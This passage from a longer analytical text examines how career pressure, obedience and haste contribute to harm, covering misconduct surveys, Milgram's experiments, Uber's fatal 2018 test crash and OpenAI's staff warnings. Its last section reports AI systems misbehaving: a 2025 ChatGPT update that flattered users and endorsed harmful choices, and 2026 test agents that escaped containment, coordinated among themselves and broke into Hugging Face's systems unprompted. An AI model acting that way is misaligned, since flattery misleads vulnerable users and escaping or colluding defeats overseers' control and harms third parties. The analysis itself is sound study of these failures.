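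Researchers in some other countries have admitted to much more. In *Questionable research practices of medical and dental faculty in Pakistan*, 91 per cent of 654 respondents said they had run a study on people without ethics approval at least once, and 61 per cent had done so more than once. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, a survey of 244 respondents in Ethiopia, found that 17.2 per cent had failed to obtain proper informed consent. Many of the unapproved studies may have been harmless questionnaires, and the surveys used different questions. But American scientists also need publications to get promoted, so career incentives are a poor explanation for such a large gap. A more likely explanation is that some universities don't enforce the rules.

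None of these percentages shows whether pressure was the reason. Martinson's team came closest by asking about funders, and 15.5 per cent of the scientists said they had changed a study's design, methods or results because of pressure from a funding source. Such a change could be anything from a sensible compromise to a suppressed finding. The National Academies cite a 1995 study in which members of more competitive departments were more likely to have seen misconduct. Competition for US research money has since increased. The National Institutes of Health funded 32 per cent of grant applications in 2001 and 18 per cent in 2015. If competition endangers subjects, injuries should have become more common over those years, other things being equal, but testing this would require a reliable count of injuries.

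The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity measured pressure directly. Gowri Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2022) invited researchers of all ranks and disciplines in the Netherlands, and 6,813 completed the survey, about a fifth of those invited. The questions on fabricating and falsifying data used randomised response, a method in which chance determines which respondents must give a fixed answer whatever the truth is. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission, but the researchers know how many fixed answers to expect and can subtract them from the total.

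By this estimate, about 4 per cent of the respondents had fabricated data in the previous three years, and about 4 per cent had falsified them. *The Search for Significance* reports that only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent admitted falsification in Martinson's survey. The extra protection the Dutch method gives respondents may explain part of this difference, although people who misunderstand the instructions can also distort its results. If protection affects answers that much, many more than ten of the American scientists may have ignored major rules on human subjects.

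Half of the Dutch respondents also said they often engaged in at least one of 11 lesser practices, such as keeping poor notes or not submitting sound studies with negative results. The odds of doing so were about 22 per cent higher for each step up the survey's scale of publication pressure. Gopalakrishna's team did not find this link for fabrication or falsification, which was less common among respondents who thought reviewers would catch it.

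The association between pressure and poor practice is modest, and the way it was measured may have inflated it. The same people reported both on the same form, and someone who has cut corners has a reason to remember being under pressure. None of the 11 practices involved hurting or deceiving research subjects, and keeping poor notes is very different from leaving a patient untreated.

Character is another possible explanation, and surveys can measure it just as imperfectly. *Personality Traits Are Associated with Research Misbehavior in Dutch Scientists* compared 535 scientists' answers to personality questions with the misbehaviour they admitted. Those who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, admitted to more. This supports the bad-character explanation, but people who are willing to manipulate others may also be more willing to admit misbehaviour. The misbehaviour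 again mostly involved data and authorship. Almost 60 per cent of the scientists admitted adding authors who had made no significant contribution, and almost 5 per cent admitted selectively deleting data to confirm a hypothesis.

### A comparison of 120 cases

Surveys miss misconduct that people will not admit, so DuBois, Anderson and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding Research Misconduct*, used published accounts of people who had been caught. They collected 120 American cases from 1980 to 2011, averaging 29 news or investigative reports each. Forty cases involved fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Another 40 involved other wrongdoing in research, mostly violations of the rules on human subjects, and 40 involved wrongdoing in medical practice. Trained assistants recorded 51 features of each case, scoring those of the working environment from 1 (no evidence) to 3.

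| Feature of the case (average score) | Fabrication, falsification or plagiarism | Other wrongdoing in research | Wrongdoing in medical practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoer had authority over others | 1.90 | 2.45 | 1.55 |
| Oversight failed | 1.65 | 2.13 | 1.78 |
| Wrongdoer gained financially | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.23 |
| Wrongdoer had conflicting roles | 1.15 | 1.75 | 1.05 |
| Victims were vulnerable | 1.07 | 1.70 | 1.68 |
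| Rules were unclear | 1.02 | 1.43 | 1.05 |

The study's best-known conclusion, that most environmental factors were nearly absent, applies only to the first column of the table. In the second column, which is closest to disregard for harm, every factor scored significantly higher. So even if these pressures explain data fraud badly, that is little evidence against the theory that they lead scientists to injure people.

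The higher scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The assistants had about 32 sources per case in the second group and 19 in the first, so they had more chances to find evidence of any factor in the second. A study of patients usually has a vulnerable victim, unlike plagiarism, which rarely does. Authority may also score high simply because investigators hold the head of a project responsible.

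Among the 40 cases of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, wrongdoers committed more violations where there was more money to be made. The rank correlation was 0.55, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.32 for failures of oversight. Cases also lasted longer when the wrongdoer was more senior (0.43), perhaps because junior staff are slower to accuse senior people or because senior people have more power to delay an inquiry. In 28 per cent of these cases, someone had already tried to report the misconduct but failed to stop it. The study did not use injuries to measure how serious a case was, so these correlations cannot show that money or rank leads to more injuries.

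The assistants also wrote a short theory of each misconduct case, and DuBois sorted the theories by theme. He found self-centred thinking in 48 per cent of them and intense pressure for a publication or grant in 33 per cent. In 13 per cent, the wrongdoers were so certain of their hypotheses that they made the data fit, an extreme case of optimism about results. These figures rest on one person's classification of other people's guesses about motives, and DuBois and colleagues present them as tentative.

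A more basic problem is that the study compared wrongdoers only with other wrongdoers, because nobody publishes detailed accounts of ordinary, decent research. DuBois and colleagues compare widespread opportunities for misconduct to oxygen. A fire needs oxygen, but knowing that a room contains it does not help predict a fire. Pressure to publish may be similar, because if nearly every laboratory has it, comparing cases of misconduct will not reveal its effect, even if it contributes to all of them.

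### Milgram and belief in science

Rewards do little to explain why people with no career in science help to hurt a research subject. The psychologist Stanley Milgram studied such people at Yale in the early 1960s. He told volunteers that they were helping to find out how punishment affects learning. Each volunteer acted as the teacher and was told to give a man in another room an electric shock for each wrong answer, in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers went all the way to 450 volts, although Milgram had told them that they could keep their small payment even if they stopped.

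Milgram argued that people who accept an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as tools for carrying out somebody else's wishes and no longer feel responsible. Other psychologists have found that the volunteers remained well aware of the man's distress. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) defend a different theory, engaged followership, which holds that people carry out harmful instructions because they identify with the cause, such as science, and not from blind obedience. They may think the shocks are unpleasant and still believe they are doing the right thing. The article opens by quoting John Heller, the former head of the division behind the Tuskegee study, who said that some officials merely followed orders and "others worked for the glory of science".

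Some of Milgram's results fit the theory. When he moved the experiment from Yale to a commercial building in Bridgeport, Connecticut, 48 per cent went to the end. This was a smaller share than at Yale, but with 40 volunteers in each version, the difference could easily be chance. The fall to 20 per cent when the person giving instructions had no academic affiliation is harder to dismiss as chance, but it may show only that people ignore someone without authority, which Milgram's theory also predicts. In a later analysis of interviews with 46 of the volunteers, 11 said without prompting that they had continued because the experiment was important. More said they had trusted that the man was not really being harmed.

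In another version of Milgram's experiment, two actors posing as fellow teachers refused to continue partway through, and only 4 of the 40 real volunteers went on to 450 volts. Many people who would have obeyed alone stopped after seeing somebody else object. This is the best experimental support for the suggestion that Robert Wilson might have acted differently at Los Alamos if he had known why Rotblat left, though Milgram's volunteers had much less to lose by quitting.

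Ethics rules now make it very difficult to repeat Milgram's full procedure, so Birney and colleagues used a milder online task. Participants had to choose one of five insulting words, such as "stupid" or "cruel", for each of 30 photographs of groups of people. The first photograph was of the Ku Klux Klan and the last was of a family walking in a park, so the task became more unpleasant as it went on. Participants could stop at any time. In the first three studies, the researchers randomly told participants that they were helping either neuroscience or social science. They expected the neuroscience group to continue for longer, because they thought people would see neuroscience as the more typical science.

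In Study 1, which involved 198 postgraduate students, the neuroscience group completed an average of 22.8 photographs and the social science group 18.1. The experimenters assigned students to the groups at random and gave both groups the same instructions, so the label probably caused the difference. The students also differed in how much they trusted scientists, but the analysis did not establish that trust explained the effect.

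The later studies weaken the result. For Study 2 the researchers recruited 520 people online and found from their comments that many had not clearly understood the task. Among the 396 who had, the neuroscience group completed 27.5 photographs on average and the social science group 25.8, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. When the researchers included everybody, the effect disappeared. There are good reasons to leave out people who misunderstood, but the researchers decided to do so after collecting the data, and the result depends on that decision.

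Study 3, with 382 participants, found no effect. Birney and colleagues ran it in December 2020, when governments were relying on social scientists to help control Covid-19, and they suggest that the public then took social science as seriously as neuroscience. Participants did rate the two as equally important, but they still rated neuroscience as the "harder" science, which was the difference the first two studies had relied on.

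Study 4 had no neuroscience or social science label, and 306 people described their impressions after finishing or quitting. Those who thought the study was proper science tended to be happier to have taken part, and those who were happier about it completed more photographs. But seeing the study as proper science had almost no direct correlation with the number completed (0.01). The questions came after the task, so people who had just insulted 30 groups may have told themselves that it was for something worthwhile.

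A smaller result from Study 3 also counts against the theory. People who said they were mainly interested in the £1.50 payment completed slightly more photographs, whereas those who thought the study worthwhile did not complete significantly more. About two-thirds of the participants in Studies 2 to 4 finished the whole task, which limited how much any motive could affect the results.

These experiments therefore provide at most suggestive evidence for engaged followership. Choosing a rude word for a photograph of a family also does not hurt the family. Even in Milgram's experiment, the volunteers were more like a nurse or technician who carries out a plan than the scientist who designed it.

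Milgram himself is a better match for that scientist. He watched volunteers sweat, tremble and stutter, and three of the 40 in his first published experiment had seizures, but he went on to run many more versions. In 1964 the psychologist Diana Baumrind publicly criticised him for exposing volunteers to this distress. He replied that 84 per cent had said in a follow-up questionnaire that they were glad to have taken part. That is reassuring about most of them, but he could not have known it when he decided to continue.

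### Hurry and unfinished projects

In the classic experiment on hurry, published in 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. An assistant told some they were already late, some they were expected right away and others they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Five of the 8 students with time to spare offered help, as did 10 of the 22 who were expected right away, but only 1 of the 10 who were told they were late. Half of the students were preparing to talk about the Good Samaritan, the biblical story of a man who stops to help a stranger, but the topic made no statistically significant difference to whether they offered help.

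Random assignment makes the experiment strong evidence that hurry can change the behaviour of people who have thought about their duties to others. But the groups were tiny, so if one unhurried student had acted differently, that group's rate of helping would have changed by more than 12 percentage points. The experiment tested whether students would spend a few minutes helping a stranger, and nobody asked them to injure him.

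The hurried students may have cared about the man. Some arrived looking anxious, and Darley and Batson suggested that they had felt torn between him and the experimenter who was waiting for them. In a 1978 experiment, Batson and other colleagues told some students that their data were essential to the research and told others that their data mattered little. Hurry reduced helping mainly among those who thought their data were essential. The students' situation in this experiment is closer to that of a doctor whose trial has a deadline, although a doctor usually has weeks to reconsider.

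Psychologists have separately studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing project because of what one has already put in. In an experiment by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985), students imagined running an aircraft company that was considering whether to spend its last million dollars on a plane that radar could not detect. A rival had just begun selling a better one. When the company had already spent nine million and the plane was 90 per cent complete, 85 per cent of the students chose to spend the last million, compared with only 17 per cent when work on the plane had not started.

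Past spending and closeness to completion went together in that story, so either could explain the answers. In 1993 Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied them separately and found that closeness to completion mattered more. Their result fits the suggestion that people are drawn to finishing a nearly complete project, apart from any wish not to waste money. It can also be sensible to pay for the last tenth of something one would not pay for in full, if the finished thing is worth having.

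In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis, Dustin Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) statistically combined the results of decades of such research. People tended to commit more when they had already invested more money or time, when the project was closer to completion, and when they were personally responsible for the original choice. Personal responsibility may help explain why the leaders who had recruited Macchiarini kept supporting him. Combining many studies reduces the risk of being misled by one odd experiment, but it can't correct a limitation that most of the experiments share. In most of them, students or managers spent imaginary money, and nobody was hurt if they continued. The experiments support the idea that people find it hard to abandon a project, but they don't show whether this is still true when people can see that the project is injuring someone.

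The National Academies concluded in 2017 that existing studies had not convincingly tested the theories about misconduct. They recommended following researchers over time, which could at least show whether pressure rises before standards fall. Because serious injuries are rare, a study of harm to people would also have to count near misses and broken safety rules.

### Explaining conduct and excusing it

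In a 2018 blog post, *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni objects to scientists admitting to bad practices and then blaming the system. He argues that one could excuse anything this way. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel, who invented data for more than 50 publications, also said that he had not withstood "the pressure to score, to publish". His colleagues did not accept this excuse, since they faced the same pressure and did not invent data. Yarkoni infers that scientists can resist incentives when they think something is truly wrong.

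He also points out that people who blame incentives rarely have evidence that behaving well would have damaged their careers. Most graduate students will never get a permanent academic post, whatever they do, and in his made-up example, cutting corners might raise someone's chance from 7 per cent to 11. He doesn't expect people to behave better once they have tenure, because they then start to worry about their students' jobs.

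Much of this is right, and it matters more when a patient is harmed. A researcher who publishes in the wrong journal to keep her job does little damage, but if she hides a risk from a volunteer for the same reason, she endangers his health to protect her career.

The objection is to using career incentives as an excuse for harm, but incentives can explain harm without excusing it. They explain it if different rewards would have led to less harm, even when the researcher could fairly have been expected to act otherwise. Most smokers never get lung cancer, but smoking still causes it. Similarly, most scientists can resist a pressure that makes misconduct more common. Stapel's honest colleagues prove that the pressure did not force him to cheat, but it may still have affected how many people cheat.

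Yarkoni comes close to accepting this in his replies to readers. He does not deny that perverse incentives exist, but asks scientists to take "some (not all)" of the responsibility for giving in to them. He compares them to drivers who speed to get home sooner and should still accept the ticket. The comparison equally supports changing the incentives, because a town can fine drivers and also narrow a road on which everybody speeds. It would be foolish not to fix the road just because the drivers are to blame.

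One reader suggested that incentives may favour people who were always more willing to compromise, rather than turn good scientists bad. Surveys taken at a single moment can't distinguish these possibilities, because either way, people who report more pressure or hold better posts may also behave worse. The difference matters for prevention, because reducing pressure should improve the conduct of current researchers if pressure changes how people behave. If it instead favours certain people, conduct will improve only once different people are hired and promoted.

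Pressure can sometimes reduce blame as well as explain what happened. A junior doctor who keeps quiet because her professor could end her career has a partial excuse, which the professor lacks. The strength of her excuse depends on what she stood to lose, what she knew and how badly the patient might be hurt, none of which can be learned from a survey of average scientists.

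## Uber's self-driving test car, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator who was supposed to watch the road had been looking down, and later pleaded guilty to a crime. Uber faced no charges, although its engineers and managers had removed or never provided several protections that might have saved Herzberg's life.

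The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and many of the company's records. Its final report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's research division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software steered, braked and changed lanes on routes that Uber had mapped. The operator had to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, ready to take over.

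### The last six seconds

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software then classified her as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
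| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

To predict an object's path, the software combined its earlier positions with a goal that depended on its type. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. Herzberg was walking across the road, but each new classification left the software with only a single position, which could not show her direction.

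The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It could predict from a person's movement that they would cross away from a crosswalk, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, so the NTSB's statement that the design made no allowance for such crossings is slightly too strong. Uber knew that people crossed roads this way, because it used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for them.

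At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over, without warning the operator. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

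After the delay, the software could brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The one-second delay probably did not decide the outcome by itself. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted force, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. By then, the software had been detecting Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross.

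The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had a better chance of preventing the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she had spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. On her previous lap, on the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

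Records from a video service show that Vasquez's account streamed a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction. The camera did not show her phone, and her lawyers later said she was listening to the show rather than watching it.

Herzberg was crossing illegally, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. She had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which the NTSB thought might have impaired her judgement. Signs told pedestrians not to cross, but a decorative brick path on the central reservation looked like a way across. Streetsblog USA, a news site that campaigns for safer streets, reports that other pedestrians had used this section before.

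### The protections Uber gave up

The Volvo came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

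Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, recreated the crash on a closed course and found that the same model either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly. After Herzberg's death, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking commands should take priority. The two systems were running together by December 2018, so Uber could have solved the problem before the crash if it had treated the work as important enough.

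Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that the operator could use alone and removed the second person. Uber said this allowed it to increase the number of test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that the change came less than five months before the crash and that Cruise, a self-driving company affiliated with General Motors, used two people. Uber's second employee had mainly taken notes and might have missed Herzberg too, but Vasquez seems very unlikely to have streamed television next to a colleague whose job was to report what happened in the car.

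A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage unless somebody reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers knew that some operators used their phones, but they checked too little to know how many. The NTSB found no evidence that anybody had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

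People who supervise a machine tend to pay less attention the more reliably it works. The NTSB cites research on this going back to 1982. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how hard the operators' job would be. Uber expected its software to make mistakes and relied on operators to catch them, so underestimating the difficulty of their job was a form of optimism about results.

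The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* says that the division had a technical team for system safety, but no separate department for operational safety, no safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did the safety manager's job. The person whose main job was to run the tests was therefore also responsible for judging their risks.

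Uber's record may have made these arrangements look safe. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and March 2018, the company recorded 37 crashes and other incidents while its software was driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber had dropped the second employee partly because everything was going so well. If he was right, this is close to what Vaughan called normalization of deviance, but Uber gave other reasons for the change.

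Twenty-five of the 37 incidents were rear-end collisions. A car that brakes hard for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind, so avoiding false alarms could also protect people. The NTSB does not say, however, how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking. It accepted that a short delay might be technically reasonable, but criticised Uber for combining the delay with a system designed not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, after removing other protections.

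### The evidence for pressure to finish

The official documents contain little direct evidence of a deadline. They show that Uber wanted more cars on the road, and that in November 2017 it stopped carrying passengers in test cars to concentrate on development and testing. The division had grown from 40 employees to more than 1,000 in about three years. The NTSB writes that, without a safety plan, the company's "norms" guided safety. These included "We finish what we start", but also "We do the right thing. Period." Company slogans are weak evidence of how people behaved, and the NTSB took these from a share filing Uber made a year after the crash.

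Five days after Herzberg's death, the New York Times reported, from internal documents and unnamed sources, that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between operator interventions. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had reported an average of about 5,600 miles in California, although companies counted interventions differently. The Times also reported that Uber hoped to launch a driverless service by the end of the year. Managers in Arizona wanted to give the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a smooth ride when he visited in April. That November, Business Insider reported that engineers had been told in an internal message to limit the number of bad experiences in each ride.

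If these reports are accurate, people at Uber had a reason besides false alarms to avoid sudden braking. The NTSB's final report does not discuss the mileage target or the planned ride, so it does not link either to the braking rule. But its findings support the newspaper's account that operators worked alone so that the company could test more.

In December 2018 the technology news site The Information published details of an email that Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, had sent to executives and lawyers five days before the crash. He warned that the cars were often in accidents because of operator or software mistakes, that some operators lacked proper training, and that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He recommended bringing back the second operator and greatly reducing the number of cars.

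Miller's figure is hard to reconcile with the 37 incidents in 18 months that Uber reported to the NTSB. He may have counted minor damage or accidents while people were driving, which Uber's list left out. His email is still the best evidence that somebody inside the company had recognised the danger. Five days was too short to retrain the operators or redesign the software, but Uber could have stopped testing on public roads within a day of reading the email, as it did everywhere the day after Herzberg died.

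Inexperience is a plausible explanation for the lack of a safety plan, since a young organisation that had grown this fast might not have one even without the pressure of a deadline. Inexperience explains the removal of the second operator less well, because Uber already had that protection and gave it up to test more cars. The official record shows that Uber accepted more risk to expand its testing, but the claim that it was hurrying to prepare a ride for its chief executive depends on journalists and their sources.

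### Who answered for the death

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The NTSB does not assign blame or determine legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

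Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor said she had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez had broken a rule she knew, and an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, so it was reasonable to hold her responsible. But she was an hourly worker who had no say in the braking rule or the decision to make operators work alone. The managers who made such decisions knew that operators sometimes used their phones, and they had more power than she did to protect the public.

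### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. It put two people in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. The software now retained an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

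Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. It also said that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, though that result was for driving at 25 mph, not the 45 mph it had allowed in Tempe. Uber set up a safety department independent of the development and testing teams, and any employee could now ask for testing to stop. At the end of 2020, it agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another self-driving company.

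### Testing on people who had not agreed

Vasquez had signed a form that allowed Uber to film her, and passengers in earlier tests had chosen to get into the cars, but nobody had asked Herzberg for her consent. No ethics review board examined the tests, because Uber was a private company studying its software, not conducting a medical trial. Yet the tests exposed people on the street to a system that its developers expected to make mistakes, and those people had no practical way to refuse.

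Uber could have provided more protections, and the benefit of self-driving cars does not justify testing them without those protections. It could not, however, have obtained consent from everybody who might cross a road in Tempe, and learner drivers also practise around people who have not agreed to the risk. Testing also has a public benefit. In 2019 the NTSB told a Senate committee that 36,560 people had died on American roads in the previous year, mostly because of human error, and that automation could significantly reduce such deaths.

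When individual consent is impossible, a government can examine the risks on the public's behalf. California required developers to apply for a permit and to test in controlled conditions first. In December 2016 it revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had refused to apply, and Uber sent the cars to Arizona. Arizona required no application for tests with an operator in the car. Its governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, but in November 2019 other companies could still test cars with operators there without applying.

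## OpenAI, 2024–2026: staff warnings and release dates

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable general AI models. It has twice gone ahead with a release or tests after its own staff expressed doubts. In April 2025 it released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged harmful ideas, although some testers had thought the model's behaviour slightly off. In July 2026 its AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped from a closed test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The New York Times later reported that two employees had warned executives that tests were poorly monitored, and that the executives had replied that the tests must proceed quickly so that models could be released on time.

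There is no report on either episode comparable to the NTSB's on the Tempe crash. The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's own accounts, journalists and former employees. The kind of harm also differed between the episodes, as the chatbot update affected people directly, while the agents breached computer security, with no reported injuries.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had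 probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

AI researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy. OpenAI said the model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one widely shared exchange, a user said they had stopped taking their medication, and the model replied that it was proud of them. Some users may have been testing the model, so a screenshot does not prove that anyone was hurt.

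Before the release, OpenAI had run automated tests of the model's abilities and personality, and safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. It had also tried the model on a small number of ordinary users and measured which version they preferred. The automated results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. But some experienced employees who had spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI did not require models to be tested for sycophancy before release, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it.

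OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable measurements and a few people's impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

The users' approval was weak evidence that the model was safe. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win approval and then tested whether people approved of it, so a model that had become too agreeable would do well. The people who made the decision had reasons for optimism, but those reasons were not evidence against the fault the testers had partly noticed.

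In the company's defence, the testers' objection was vague. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If such false alarms were common, releasing updates despite testers' doubts may have been a sensible policy that failed this time. But the fault was foreseeable, and OpenAI had reason to check for flattery when it added users' ratings to the training. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic, a rival company, had published evidence that people's ratings sometimes favour flattering answers over correct ones.

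OpenAI does not mention a deadline in its account, so the update is poor evidence for the pressure to finish. Commercial incentives are a more plausible influence, because people probably use a chatbot more if they like it. However, OpenAI has published nothing showing that anyone argued for the release on those grounds.

The company completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company did not say how many of them had talked to the faulty version about anything personal. OpenAI lost little by going back to a model it already had, whereas the Tuskegee officials would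 have had to give up decades of observations.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the measurements looked good. The promise to block launches covered public releases, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal tests.

### Reports of delusion and lawsuits over deaths

A New York Times article in June 2025 described people whose conversations with ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions, and prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on sycophancy at OpenAI. Some people had reported such experiences before the April update, so the update cannot explain all of them. A person who is becoming delusional may also talk to a chatbot more, so it is hard to tell from one person's story how much the chatbot contributed.

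In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies that it caused the death and says that the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. By the end of that year no court had ruled on whether ChatGPT had caused any of the deaths.

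Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the faulty update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. But his parents allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in May 2024, a day before an event at Google. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that some employees felt rushed through the safety tests for that launch. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

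### The warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet, which the test was supposed to prevent, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for ways to pass. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

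OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, gives the dates on which its staff noticed that something was wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What staff at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents using the internet when they should not have | The tests and training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
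| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service, and responders found that someone had tampered with it | They took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | No new sign | They restarted the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems | The tests continued |
| 19–21 July | Another alert led them to the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July | They began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and made OpenAI's role public |

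The responders on 27 June knew that the agents were exchanging messages, but the leaders who handled the crash eight days later did not know that the agents had set up a way to communicate, or see why it mattered. They repaired the service and let the tests resume. People inside the company had seen parts of the danger, but the warning did not reach those who could have acted on it. This kind of isolation can arise in any large organisation, even when nobody is trying to keep a secret.

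The decision on 27 June looks more like the normalization of deviance. Agents had been breaking the rules for weeks without obvious damage, and the on-call staff let a test continue after learning that it had set off the alert. However, Vaughan's engineers knew what they were accepting, and OpenAI's leaders can't have come to accept a pattern they did not know about.

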